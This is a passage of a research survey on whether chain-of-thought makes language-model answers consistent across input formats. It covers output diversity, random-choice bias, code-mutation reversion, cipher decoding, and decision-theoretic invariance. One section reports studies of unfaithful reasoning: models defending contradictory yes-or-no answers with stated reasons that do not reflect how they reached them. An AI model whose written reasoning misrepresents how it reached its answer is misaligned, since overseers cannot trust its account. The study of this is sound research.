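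A probe or an attention map can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests use of the information directly, by copying activations from one run of a model into another and checking whether the answer changes. For the greengrocer's list, a researcher would run the model on a CSV with 19 pears and save the activations at the token for that number, then run it on the JSON with 9 pears and substitute the saved activations at the corresponding token. If the answer changed from "apples" to "pears", that would show that the model can use a quantity read from a CSV when answering from a JSON list. Patching at the end of the prompt would be less informative, because activations there may already contain the answer "pears", and copying them would show only that the model prepares its answer in the same way for both formats.

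## Questions with no single right answer: does chain-of-thought itself reduce variety?

In most of the experiments so far, accuracy could explain why answers became more alike, because a model that is right in every form also gives the same answer in every form. Questions with no single right answer rule this explanation out. Suppose the greengrocer asks a model which fruit to put in the shop window. If written steps make the model recommend plums more often, accuracy can't be the reason, since plums are no more correct than pears. If steps make answers more alike for some other reason, the effect should be easiest to see on such questions.

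Most of the evidence, however, concerns variety among repeated answers to one prompt, not differences between forms. As with sharpening, variety within each form can fall while differences between forms grow. Suppose that without reasoning steps, a model splits evenly between "plums" and "pears" for both the CSV and the JSON. If adding steps made it consistently answer "plums" for the CSV and "pears" for the JSON, its answers would vary less within each form but differ more between them.

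Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. They asked models to pick at random from the list "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models favoured "up". When the list began "up, down, left, right", the models favoured "left" and "right". Each prompt produced too little variety, but the favourite changed with the order of the words. Repeated samples of one prompt therefore give only indirect evidence about whether answers are uniform across input representations.

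### Removing the trace from a reasoning model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested whether the trace reduces the variety of a model's answers. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The base model had learned only to continue text. The developers trained it further into a Think model, which writes a trace before answering, and an Instruct model, which answers directly. The researchers also ran the Think model with an empty trace already filled in, so that it went straight to its answer.

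The 15 tasks had up to 817 prompts each, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers deleted the reasoning traces and measured the average distance between the embeddings of the 16 answers, where 0 means the answers mean practically the same thing. Averaged over all tasks, this distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The table shows six tasks that allow many good answers.

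| Task | Base | Think | Think, empty trace | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| Users' requests (WildBench) | 0.335 | 0.173 | 0.181 | 0.118 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 0.202 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.207 |
| Summaries of news (CNN/DM) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.072 |
| Summaries of news (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.081 |

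Karouzos and colleagues conclude that suppressing the trace does not restore variety on any task, and that the loss is in the model's weights. The first two rows support this conclusion. On contested topics, removing the trace recovered only about 3% of the variety that the Think model had lost, and the Instruct model, which writes no trace, was just as narrow. However, they mention a small rise in variety for stories.

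The results on summaries contradict the conclusion. Without a reasoning trace, the variety of the TL;DR summaries doubled, to almost the base model's level, and variety also rose substantially on the two news tasks. But quality fell. An automatic judge preferred the Think model's TL;DR summaries to the reference summaries 38.2% of the time with a trace and 12.5% without. On CNN/DM, the figures were 97.8% and 49.6%. Some of the added variety may therefore come from summaries that fail in different ways. The researchers separated good answers from bad ones on six tasks with checkable answers, but not on summaries, so it is unclear how much useful variety came back.

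Embeddings could also miss a change of opinion, since "yes" and "no" answers to the same question share most of their subject matter. A second measure used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers contradict each other, with values above 1 when contradiction outweighs agreement. The trace again made almost no difference on contested topics, where Think scored 1.04 with a trace and 1.02 without one. Instruct scored 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the contradictions reflect a range of views or incoherence.

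Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, removed 62% of the base model's variety and accounted for most of the Think model's loss. The researchers think the likely cause is that the roughly 2.3 million examples came from only two other models. The developers then trained the Instruct model from this fine-tuned model, using answers from more sources and without traces. It regained some variety, then lost it again in the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. But because the two sets of examples differ in both their number of sources and whether they contain traces, learning from traces could have contributed to the loss, even if writing them did not.

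Olmo's direct answers may also contain reasoning. With their thinking mode off, the six models in *Thinking Inertia* (2026) still often wrote reasoning in their answers, least on yes-or-no questions and most on open-ended ones. If Olmo did the same, the experiment would underestimate the effect of written steps on the open-ended tasks in the table.

### Stories with and without thinking

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared plots instead of wording. They had each model write two stories for each of 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. A judge then read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. A model's self-similarity is how often the judge, given one of the model's stories, chose the model's other story over one the model didn't write.

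With thinking switched on, Qwen3's self-similarity rose from 83.5% to 89.8%, so its stories became slightly more alike. For OLMo 3.1, D K and Hatzel compared two separately trained models, one that thinks and one that doesn't. Their self-similarity differed by only 3.7 points, and it is unclear which was higher. The paper describes the thinking model's as lower but gives the figures as "93.5 vs 89.8", which would make it higher if the thinking figure comes first, as it does in the Qwen3 comparison in the same sentence. They conclude that thinking has at most a mild effect, which depends on the model family.

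Even the Qwen3 result is weak evidence, because a self-similarity score depends on the other stories in the pool. The same human stories scored 6.8% in a pool with frontier models, 21.6% with mid-sized open models and 50.0% with small OLMo models. A six-point shift could therefore partly reflect how the other stories were written. The judge was also a small trained model that agreed with human judges 77% of the time.

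The paper's sampling results again suggest that training contributes to the uniformity. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, cut self-similarity from 99.2% to 76.9% in a small OLMo model that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, but had little effect on the versions with further training.

### Random choices

Requests for a random choice have no single right answer, but they have a right distribution, so variety is easy to judge. Gu and colleagues asked models for one random value, such as a digit from 0 to 9, in 1,024 separate runs. In their traces, the models usually described the task correctly and then settled on a favoured value. In one trace, Gemini 2.5 Flash stated that each digit should have a one in ten chance, then picked 7.

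Turning off thinking mode didn't remove the bias. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-8B without thinking answered 42 every time, so in this case the thinking trace had, if anything, added variety.

Gu and colleagues also read the probabilities of the ten digits directly, with thinking off, and published them for two reasoning models and their base models. From these figures, the total variation distance from a uniform distribution works out as follows:

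| Model family | Base model | Reasoning model, thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.11 | 0.65 |

None of these models wrote a trace before choosing, so the bias must come from the training that followed the base model.

Written steps did produce variety when the prompt supplied the randomness. Given a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could convert it into a digit step by step, and the resulting digits passed a statistical test for uniformity. Without such a number, the model has to generate its own. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that step-by-step procedures fail to fix the problem because the number the model draws inside its trace is already biased.

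### Higher average accuracy, less reliable answers

Reasoning in steps can also make repeated answers less consistent, as an experiment on questions with right answers showed. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School technical report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 198 difficult science questions from GPQA, asking each question 25 times per prompt. One prompt asked for the answer without any explanation or thinking, and another added "Think step by step."

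For the five non-reasoning models, chain-of-thought prompting generally raised average accuracy, by as much as 13.5 percentage points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). The results were mixed when the researchers counted only questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times. On this stricter measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points, GPT-4o hardly changed, and the other three declined. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points, or a net 34 questions.

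Chain-of-thought can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of questions it always gets right. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40 of 100 questions are easy for a model and 60 are hard. Without steps, it always gets the easy ones right and gets the hard ones right 20% of the time, for an average of 52%. With steps, its accuracy is 98% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, and the average rises to 69.2%. But at 98% accuracy, the chance of answering a question correctly 25 times in a row is only about 60%, so the number of questions it gets right in all 25 tries falls from 40 to about 24.

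The new errors may occur because a trace gives the model many more chances to go wrong. A direct answer may take one or two sampled tokens, whereas a trace takes hundreds, and a mistake in any of them can change the result. The stricter measure doesn't capture variety in general, though, since a model that gives the same wrong answer 25 times also fails it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found a similar split in a test of factual recall. In models built to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, thinking increased the share of questions answered correctly nearly every time. In the three Gemma 3 models, a chain-of-thought prompt increased the share answered correctly at least occasionally but reduced the share answered reliably. The effect of reasoning steps on consistency may therefore depend on whether a model has learned to use them. Training doesn't fully explain the effect, however,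 since in the Wharton experiment a step-by-step prompt lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, by 13.1 points on the stricter measure.

### Opinions, moral judgements and risk

Models gave near-identical opinions on repeated runs even before reasoning models existed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, who found little or no variation in GPT-3.5's repeated answers to several nuanced social science questions. They called this a "correct answer" effect because the model answered as if each question had a single correct answer.

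Studies of simulated surveys have found no consistent effect from adding reasoning steps. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), direct and chain-of-thought prompts produced similar accuracy and diversity. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) tested two Qwen3 reasoning models and found that their traces didn't consistently bring the distribution of answers closer to that of human respondents, and sometimes moved it further away. Chen and colleagues' trace swaps suggest a possible reason: a trace largely fixed the top answer but not the order of the others.

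If researchers score opinions against an answer key, accuracy can again affect how much answers agree. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) reports that accuracy on subjective questions was highest when models had to think longest. Greater agreement on such a benchmark could come from answers converging on the key.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) measured models' appetite for risk under neutral, cautious and aggressive prompts. Scores varied less across the prompts for reasoning models than for ordinary models. The prompts called for different attitudes, so the scores should have differed, and their similarity shouldn't be read as consistency. The reasoning models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their reasoning traces.

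In moral dilemmas, a template can broaden the content of a trace while fixing its layout. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, had models reason in five set parts, which included listing everyone affected and stating what was uncertain. The template reduced the share of traces that named at most one affected party from up to 31% with ordinary chain-of-thought to under 1%. Similar moral reasoning doesn't guarantee similar choices. Kasat (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave six dilemmas to 13 models and found that some models chose actions at odds with their own stated justification, whatever the prompting strategy.

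Moore and colleagues come closest to testing different forms of the same question. They compared answers to value questions across paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Large models were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants. The researchers took the multiple-choice answers directly from the probabilities the models gave each option, so models can answer opinion questions fairly uniformly without written steps.

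Base models were more consistent in that study than fine-tuned ones, even though base models varied far more from run to run in the Olmo experiment. Part of the reason may be trivial, since a model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability on every question will often change its answer between runs, but its probabilities will be the same for every form of the question.

### How far the claim holds

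The evidence doesn't support a general claim that chain-of-thought makes outputs more alike. When models wrote out steps, variety fell in summaries and perhaps slightly in stories, hardly changed on contested topics, and rose in Qwen3-8B's random numbers. Post-training is a better-supported cause of sameness, and it narrows answers whether or not the model writes steps. These findings make it more likely that steps produce uniform answers to arithmetic or table questions by helping the model read or solve the problem, rather than by narrowing answers in general.

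None of these studies compares opinions across input forms both with and without reasoning steps. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) has much of the necessary design. It runs moral scenarios repeatedly on five frontier models, in an instant mode and a thinking mode, but would also need to present each scenario in several forms. For risk, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) predicts that models' choices between bets will depend on framing, but leaves this untested.

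The greengrocer's window question could serve as such a test. A researcher would present the stock list as a sentence, as CSV and as JSON, and for each form collect many forced answers and many answers after a templated trace. If the template reduced the divergence between forms but left the entropy within each form unchanged, it would have made the model less sensitive to form without narrowing its range of answers. If both fell, the template might simply be pushing the model towards one fruit.

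## Experiments that keep the form and change the content

A template that pushes a model towards one fruit can produce the same answer in every format, so experimenters also need to test whether the answer changes when the content does. They can keep the stock list as a CSV, raise the number of pears from 9 to 19, and check that the answer changes to pears.

The same distance measures apply, but here the distance should be large. The total variation distance should be near 0 between the CSV and the JSON of one list, and near 1 between the CSV with 9 pears and the CSV with 19. Suppose that under one template, the model answers apples with probability 0.97 and pears with probability 0.03 for every form of the first list, and apples with 0.60 and pears with 0.40 for every form of the second. Uniformity across forms is perfect for both lists, but the distance between the lists is only 0.37, and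 the model is wrong about the second list 60% of the time.

The change to the content should be as small as possible, so that the problem stays about as hard as before and keeps everything that might prompt the old answer, such as the layout and the other numbers.

### One changed symbol in a program

In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test by asking models to predict the output of short Python programs for a given input. They then mutated each program by making one small edit, such as changing a plus to a minus or a 1 to a 0. They kept only mutations that still ran and gave a different output for the same input. From these, they chose the one whose executed lines were most similar to the original's, so that the mutated program would be about equally hard.

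One of their examples is a function that copies part of a list:

```
def slice(lst, start, end):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(lst)):
        if i >= start and i < end:
            result.append(lst[i])
    return result
```

The input is the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 with a start of 2 and an end of 5. Python counts positions from 0, so positions 2, 3 and 4 satisfy the condition and the output is [30, 40, 50]. The mutation changes ">=" to ">". Position 2 no longer qualifies, and the output becomes [40, 50]. Each prediction then counts towards one of four scores:

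| Program in the prompt | Prediction [30, 40, 50] | Prediction [40, 50] |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with >= | Original correctness | Original reversion |
| Mutated, with > | Mutation reversion | Mutation correctness |

Any other prediction is an ordinary error. Reversion is more informative because it means the model gave the right answer to a program it wasn't shown.

One set of programs contained 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching. GPT-4o proposed most of them and wrote the code for all of them. Another set contained 100 programs that the researchers assembled at random from basic list operations, so these programs are unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. Every program came with three inputs, and every model answered each problem five times. The table shows percentages for six of the ten models.

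| Model | Common: original right | Common: mutated right | Common: reverted on mutated | Random: original right | Random: mutated right | Random: reverted on mutated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 0.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 100.0 | 95.7 | 3.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 0.1 |
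| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 0.0 |

The first three are ordinary models and the last three are reasoning models. Most of the ordinary models' errors on mutated common functions were reversions, though this is approximate because the reversion scores leave out programs that return true or false. The mutations weren't difficult in themselves. GPT-4o scored lower on the random programs than on the common ones before mutation, but higher after it (93.5% against 80.1%). Its familiarity with the common functions seems to have led it to give their original outputs.

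Writing out the steps did not prevent this. The ordinary models' prompt was close to a line-by-line instruction. It included a worked example and told them to execute the program step by step, exactly as written, even if it was incorrect. A model could follow the layout of such a prompt, still end with [30, 40, 50], and give that answer just as consistently if the function came as pseudocode or a flowchart. We can't tell from the scores whether the model misread the ">" or read it correctly and then wrote the usual result.

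Part of the reversion may come from the function's name. The mutated function is still called "slice", whereas the random programs have names like "f1". Renaming the common functions would show how much of the reversion depends on the name and how much on the familiar code.

The reasoning models almost never reverted, and their prompt included neither an example nor an instruction to work in steps. QwQ-32B had a reversion rate of 3.0%, compared with 26.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is the same size and comes from the same developer. The two models also differ in training, so the longer trace may not fully explain the gap.

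In a second experiment, the researchers showed each model both versions of a program, without mentioning mutations, and asked it to choose the one it was more confident about. o3-mini chose the original 97.4% of the time for common functions, but only about half the time for random programs. So it still preferred familiar code, even though this preference no longer made its answers worse.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

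Reversing a comparison changes the right answer without adding or removing any facts. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) built 4,834 pairs of questions about places, people, books, films and songs, each pair containing a comparison and its reverse. They asked 15 models and one pretrained baseline to think step by step before answering yes or no.

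One pair of questions is about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In the published response, the stated reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, in 126 of 200 runs. This time the stated reason was that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense. In other pairs, models changed the facts instead, for example by giving the same film different release dates in the two responses.

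Both responses have numbered steps, a conclusion and a final "no", but their judgements contradict each other. If every answer was yes or no, the total variation distance between the two sets of answers is 0.99 − 0.63 = 0.36. It would be 1 for a model that always correctly identified which place was further south.

The researchers flag a pair of questions as unfaithful, meaning the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, when three conditions hold. Accuracy on the two questions must differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model must lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of that type, such as those asking which book is shorter. The less accurate question must be the one whose right answer goes against the lean.

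| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

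These rates measure a lean towards one word, which is related to content sensitivity but different from it. Let A_yes be the accuracy on the question whose right answer is yes, and A_no the accuracy on the other. If the model always answers yes or no, then

lean = A_yes − A_no

sensitivity = A_yes + A_no − 1

For the river and the salt flat, A_yes is 0.37 and A_no is 0.99, so the lean is −0.62 and the sensitivity is 0.36. A model that answered both questions at random would have a sensitivity of zero, but its lean would also be zero, so the researchers' criteria would not flag it. A low rate in the table can therefore mean that the model answers correctly, guesses evenly or declines to answer. Declining matters for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave at least one "unknown" answer to 27.1% of the questions with 1,024 thinking tokens, but to only 6.5% with 64,000. Some of the extra contradictions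 with the larger budget arose because the model's reasoning led it to an answer where it had previously given "unknown".

Ambiguous questions inflated the earliest results. Stricter filtering lowered the rates of flagged contradictions from 3.2–19.6% across models to 0.04–13.5%. One of the researchers checked a sample of the remaining pairs by hand and judged about 2% ambiguous, which is higher than the flagged rate of most models in the lower half of the table. Ambiguity could therefore explain many of the best models' contradictions, but not GPT-4o-mini's. When the researchers restricted the test to places with nearly the same longitude or latitude, where "south of" or "east of" is hard to misread, GPT-4o-mini still had a rate of 9.06%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had no contradictions.

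The questions also favour obscure subjects, so a model may recall different facts when the order changes. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that the model often leans towards an answer before it writes any steps. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations while it read the prompt. The best probe predicted about two thirds of the variation in how often the model answered yes to a type of question, including for subjects left out of the probe's training. They picked that probe from many layers and positions, so the figure is probably somewhat high. In a median of 18% of flagged pairs, the model cited the same facts both times and changed only the argument. In those cases, the question's wording seems to have favoured an answer that the model then defended in its steps.

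### Decoding one letter at a time

An older experiment shows how a templated trace can be right while the answer is wrong. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked models to decode shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. The prompt demonstrated a template with one numbered line per letter, followed by the decoded word. The researchers kept this template and varied the seven-letter words and the shift.

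GPT-4 got almost nothing right at most shifts without steps and averaged 32% with them. Three things affected its accuracy:

- Accuracy fell as the number of places to count grew. It recovered for shifts above 20, apparently because the model could count forward instead, so that a shift of 25 takes one step. The effective number of steps for a shift of n is the smaller of n and 26 − n.
- Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which should be the hardest by that count. People on internet forums use this shift to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, so the model had probably seen many examples.
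- Accuracy was higher when the decoded word was a common one, such as "shrines", than when it was a nonsense string, such as "xcbrouw".

The researchers also checked whether the letters in the trace spelled the right word. The table gives the number of right traces and right answers per 100 words.

| Shift | Decoded word | Trace right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | Nonsense | 21 | 8 |
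| 13 | Common | 16 | 70 |
| 13 | Nonsense | 16 | 26 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 carried out the steps equally well for common words and nonsense words, but its final answers were right 70% of the time for common words and 26% for nonsense words. It often replaced the letters it had written with a likelier word. For example, if the steps spell S, T, A, Z, it may answer "STAY". This corrects a faulty trace when the true word is common, but it also produces wrong answers from correct traces when the true word is not. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer after 14 of its 21 correct traces for nonsense words.

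The content of the written steps still affected GPT-4's accuracy. When the researchers told it to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, it did about as badly as without steps. The arithmetic was within its ability, since it could do an equivalent task with numbers almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought combined memorisation with a noisy form of real reasoning. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

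### Models trained only on letter puzzles

The training data of large models is mostly secret, so nobody can say exactly which problems are new to them. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their own models, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, only on strings of letters. One operation shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the trace records the intermediate string.

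On combinations from training, the models reproduced the whole chain perfectly. The researchers then trained on three of the four combinations and tested the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. The intermediate string was always right, but the final answer was right only 0.01% of the time. The models had apparently treated the new problem as the most similar one from training. For APPLE, that would mean writing PPLEA correctly and then applying the alphabet shift to get CCYRN, instead of moving the first letter again to get PLEAP.

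Reversing the order of two different operations had the opposite effect. The models wrote the wrong intermediate string every time but still gave the right answer every time, because the two operations give the same result in either order. Someone checking only final answers would have concluded that the models handled the new problem, so the altered problem has to have a different right answer from the original.

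Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reproduces patterns from training and fails even when problems differ moderately from them. They support this with a theorem in which the expected error on new problems is at most

training error + 2BΔ + a sampling term

where B is the largest possible loss and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test problems. The theorem adds little. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B, which no error can exceed anyway. A test made up entirely of new combinations has a Δ of 1, so the theorem permits any result from perfect accuracy to complete failure. The experiments have to carry the argument.

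In a published reply, *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is far too small to draw conclusions from about reasoning models. He adds that shifting letters is computation and not reasoning, because the model never has to weigh options or abandon a bad approach. He also objects that the paper doesn't compare the models with people, who also do worse on unfamiliar problems.

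The current version of the paper partly answers the point about size by including larger models trained from scratch and reporting similar trends in LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning on the letter puzzles. But fine-tuning on a narrow set of puzzles may teach even a capable model a narrow habit, which wouldn't show that its reasoning on ordinary problems is equally narrow. The paper also lists the unknown training data of commercial models as a limitation. Without that data, a defender of the theory can explain any success by supposing that the problem resembled something in training.

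Goedecke's distinction between computation and reasoning matters less for templated prompts. Reading a table line by line and picking the largest count is computation in his sense, and it would matter if a model failed to carry out a known operation in a new combination on such a task.

Later theory suggests when such combinations should work. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove that the expected error on a new multi-step problem is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its single steps. If the final answer is wrong, some step must have been the first to fail, and a model that errs on a step must have given the right token a probability of at most one half, which shows up as a loss on that step. If a model gets each of 20 steps wrong 1% of the time, the chain goes wrong at most 20%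 of the time, even if the combination never appeared in training.

The steps must be familiar, however, and the current state must contain everything the next step needs. In the researchers' experiments, models trained on written steps extended them to longer and new combinations, and tracking the state explicitly was crucial. These conditions may reconcile the two papers. Zhao and colleagues' models had seen the second operation used as a final step, but never after itself. If the model reads the whole request at each step, that final step is also new to it, and the theorem does not apply. For a line-by-line prompt, this suggests having the model write the running result, such as "largest so far: apples, 14", after every line.

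The choice of training problems matters too. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small transformer trained by reinforcement learning on chain problems that needed at most four steps later solved problems that needed up to eleven. According to the paper's theory, this kind of success depends on having enough simple examples in training.

### How far the older failures persist

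In the mutation experiment, the failure had nearly disappeared by early 2025. Reasoning models answered 95% to 100% of the mutated programs correctly, including solutions to programming-contest problems published after their training data ended. Contradictory answers to reversed questions had also become rare in the strongest models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, then a recent model, still contradicted itself on about one pair in 46. The newest models in both studies date from 2025, so neither rate measures current systems.

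*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) bears on the claim that models fail when chains grow longer. It gave sixteen open-weight models chains of simple inferences ("if A then B; A; therefore B") over random symbols. At 128 steps, all five instruction-tuned models still had perfect scores. Two of the reasoning models dropped, phi4-reasoning:plus to 95% and deepseek-r1:14b to 85%. The models could not have recalled facts about random symbols, so most of them can evidently apply a familiar step many times to unfamiliar material.

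Besides changing a problem's length, an experiment could redirect one link in the middle of the chain so that it ends at a different symbol. This would test whether the model's answer follows the links or the usual pattern. An intact chain always leads where its links suggest, much as the original "slice" function always does what its name suggests.

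## Whether consistency is evidence of reasoning: the philosophical and statistical argument

A model that passes both kinds of test gives the same answer to every form of the stock list and a different answer when the number of pears rises to 19. A reasoner would do the same. Whether the model is reasoning depends partly on what "reasoning" means, and people who disagree about whether it is often mean different things by the word.

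### Process, behaviour and success

How consistency bears on reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, surveyed definitions and found that most come down to thinking about something logically and systematically. In this sense, reasoning is a process in which a system reaches its conclusion by following the content of the premises. Other researchers use "reasoning" for a pattern of behaviour in which answers respect logical relations, whatever produces them. In benchmarks, it usually means success on problems that people solve by reasoning.

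| Meaning | What it requires for the stock list | What consistency across forms contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Something in the model compares the counts, and the answer comes from that comparison | Indirect evidence |
| Behaviour | The answer stays the same across forms and changes when a different item becomes the most plentiful | Half of the requirement |
| Success | The answer is right on most lists | Nothing beyond accuracy |

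If reasoning means succeeding at tasks, strong models clearly reason, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how they reach their answers. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) mention a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as an example of what models can do. They also mention failures at multiplication, and suspect that models reach right answers by mechanisms unlike human ones.

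### Why a reasoner should be consistent

The clearest argument comes from decision theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) write in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They call this invariance and consider it so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it. A choice should depend on its outcomes, which a new description doesn't change. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to belief. If a model's confidence concerns the state of the world, two phrasings with the same meaning must get the same confidence.

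Breaking the principle can cost people money. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% took the opposite pair, which has the same odds but wins $250 or loses $750, so it is $10 better either way. When people saw the combined gambles instead, they always chose the better one.

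Tversky and Kahneman describe two mechanisms that would guarantee invariance. One is to convert every version of a problem into a standard form before judging it, as a transcription does. The other is to value each option at its average payoff, which requires no standard form. Someone who did this would prefer a 25% chance of $1,000, worth $250 on average, to a sure $240, however the options were grouped. We therefore can't tell from consistent choices which process produced them.

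In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) connect thought with a different regularity, which they call systematicity. They point out that nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might well know one sentence and not the other, because each entry stands alone. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by the structure of the two thoughts, which consist of the same parts in different roles. They expect inference to be systematic too, so a mind that can conclude P from "P and Q and R" should also be able to conclude P from "P and Q".

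Systematicity is the ability to solve different problems that share a structure, whereas invariance concerns different forms of the same problem. For example, a model that can find the largest count when it belongs to the apples should also find it when the apples and pears swap counts. Systematicity is therefore closer to content sensitivity than to consistency. Fodor and Pylyshyn used it to argue that the mind is not a neural network of the kind then popular, because the design of such a network doesn't guarantee that it will be systematic. But they accepted that a network could implement a structured system, so on their argument, systematic behaviour in a language model would be a reason to look for structure inside it.

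Li and colleagues combine these ideas in a list of 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science. Four of them are invariants, which they define as properties that any valid reasoning must have, however the system carries it out:

- logical coherence, or freedom from contradiction;
- compositionality, which means building complex meanings from simpler parts;
- productivity, the ability to form unlimited new thoughts from a finite stock;
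- conceptual processing, which means working with concepts and relations beyond the surface form of a problem.

Of the invariants, conceptual processing is the closest to consistency across representations. The invariants describe what a reasoner computes, not how it does so. A system that violates them therefore falls short of the standard they set, but one that satisfies them could still work in many different ways.

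### People break the rule while reasoning

Invariance is a norm for ideal reasoners, and much of Tversky and Kahneman's paper is about violations of it. In one study, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer after reading the same statistics, presented as either survival rates or death rates. Nobody dies during radiation treatment, and 44% of those who read death rates chose it, compared with 18% of those who read survival rates. The wording affected experienced physicians just as much as patients. These people were presumably thinking about the treatments, even though their choices depended on how the statistics were presented.

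Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared people with 46 language models on everyday scenarios. In one, the coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose colder. When the scenario used stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% chose colder. Such irrelevant details affected the models in similar ways. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that critics who take this sensitivity as proof that models don't really reason would have to conclude the same about people.

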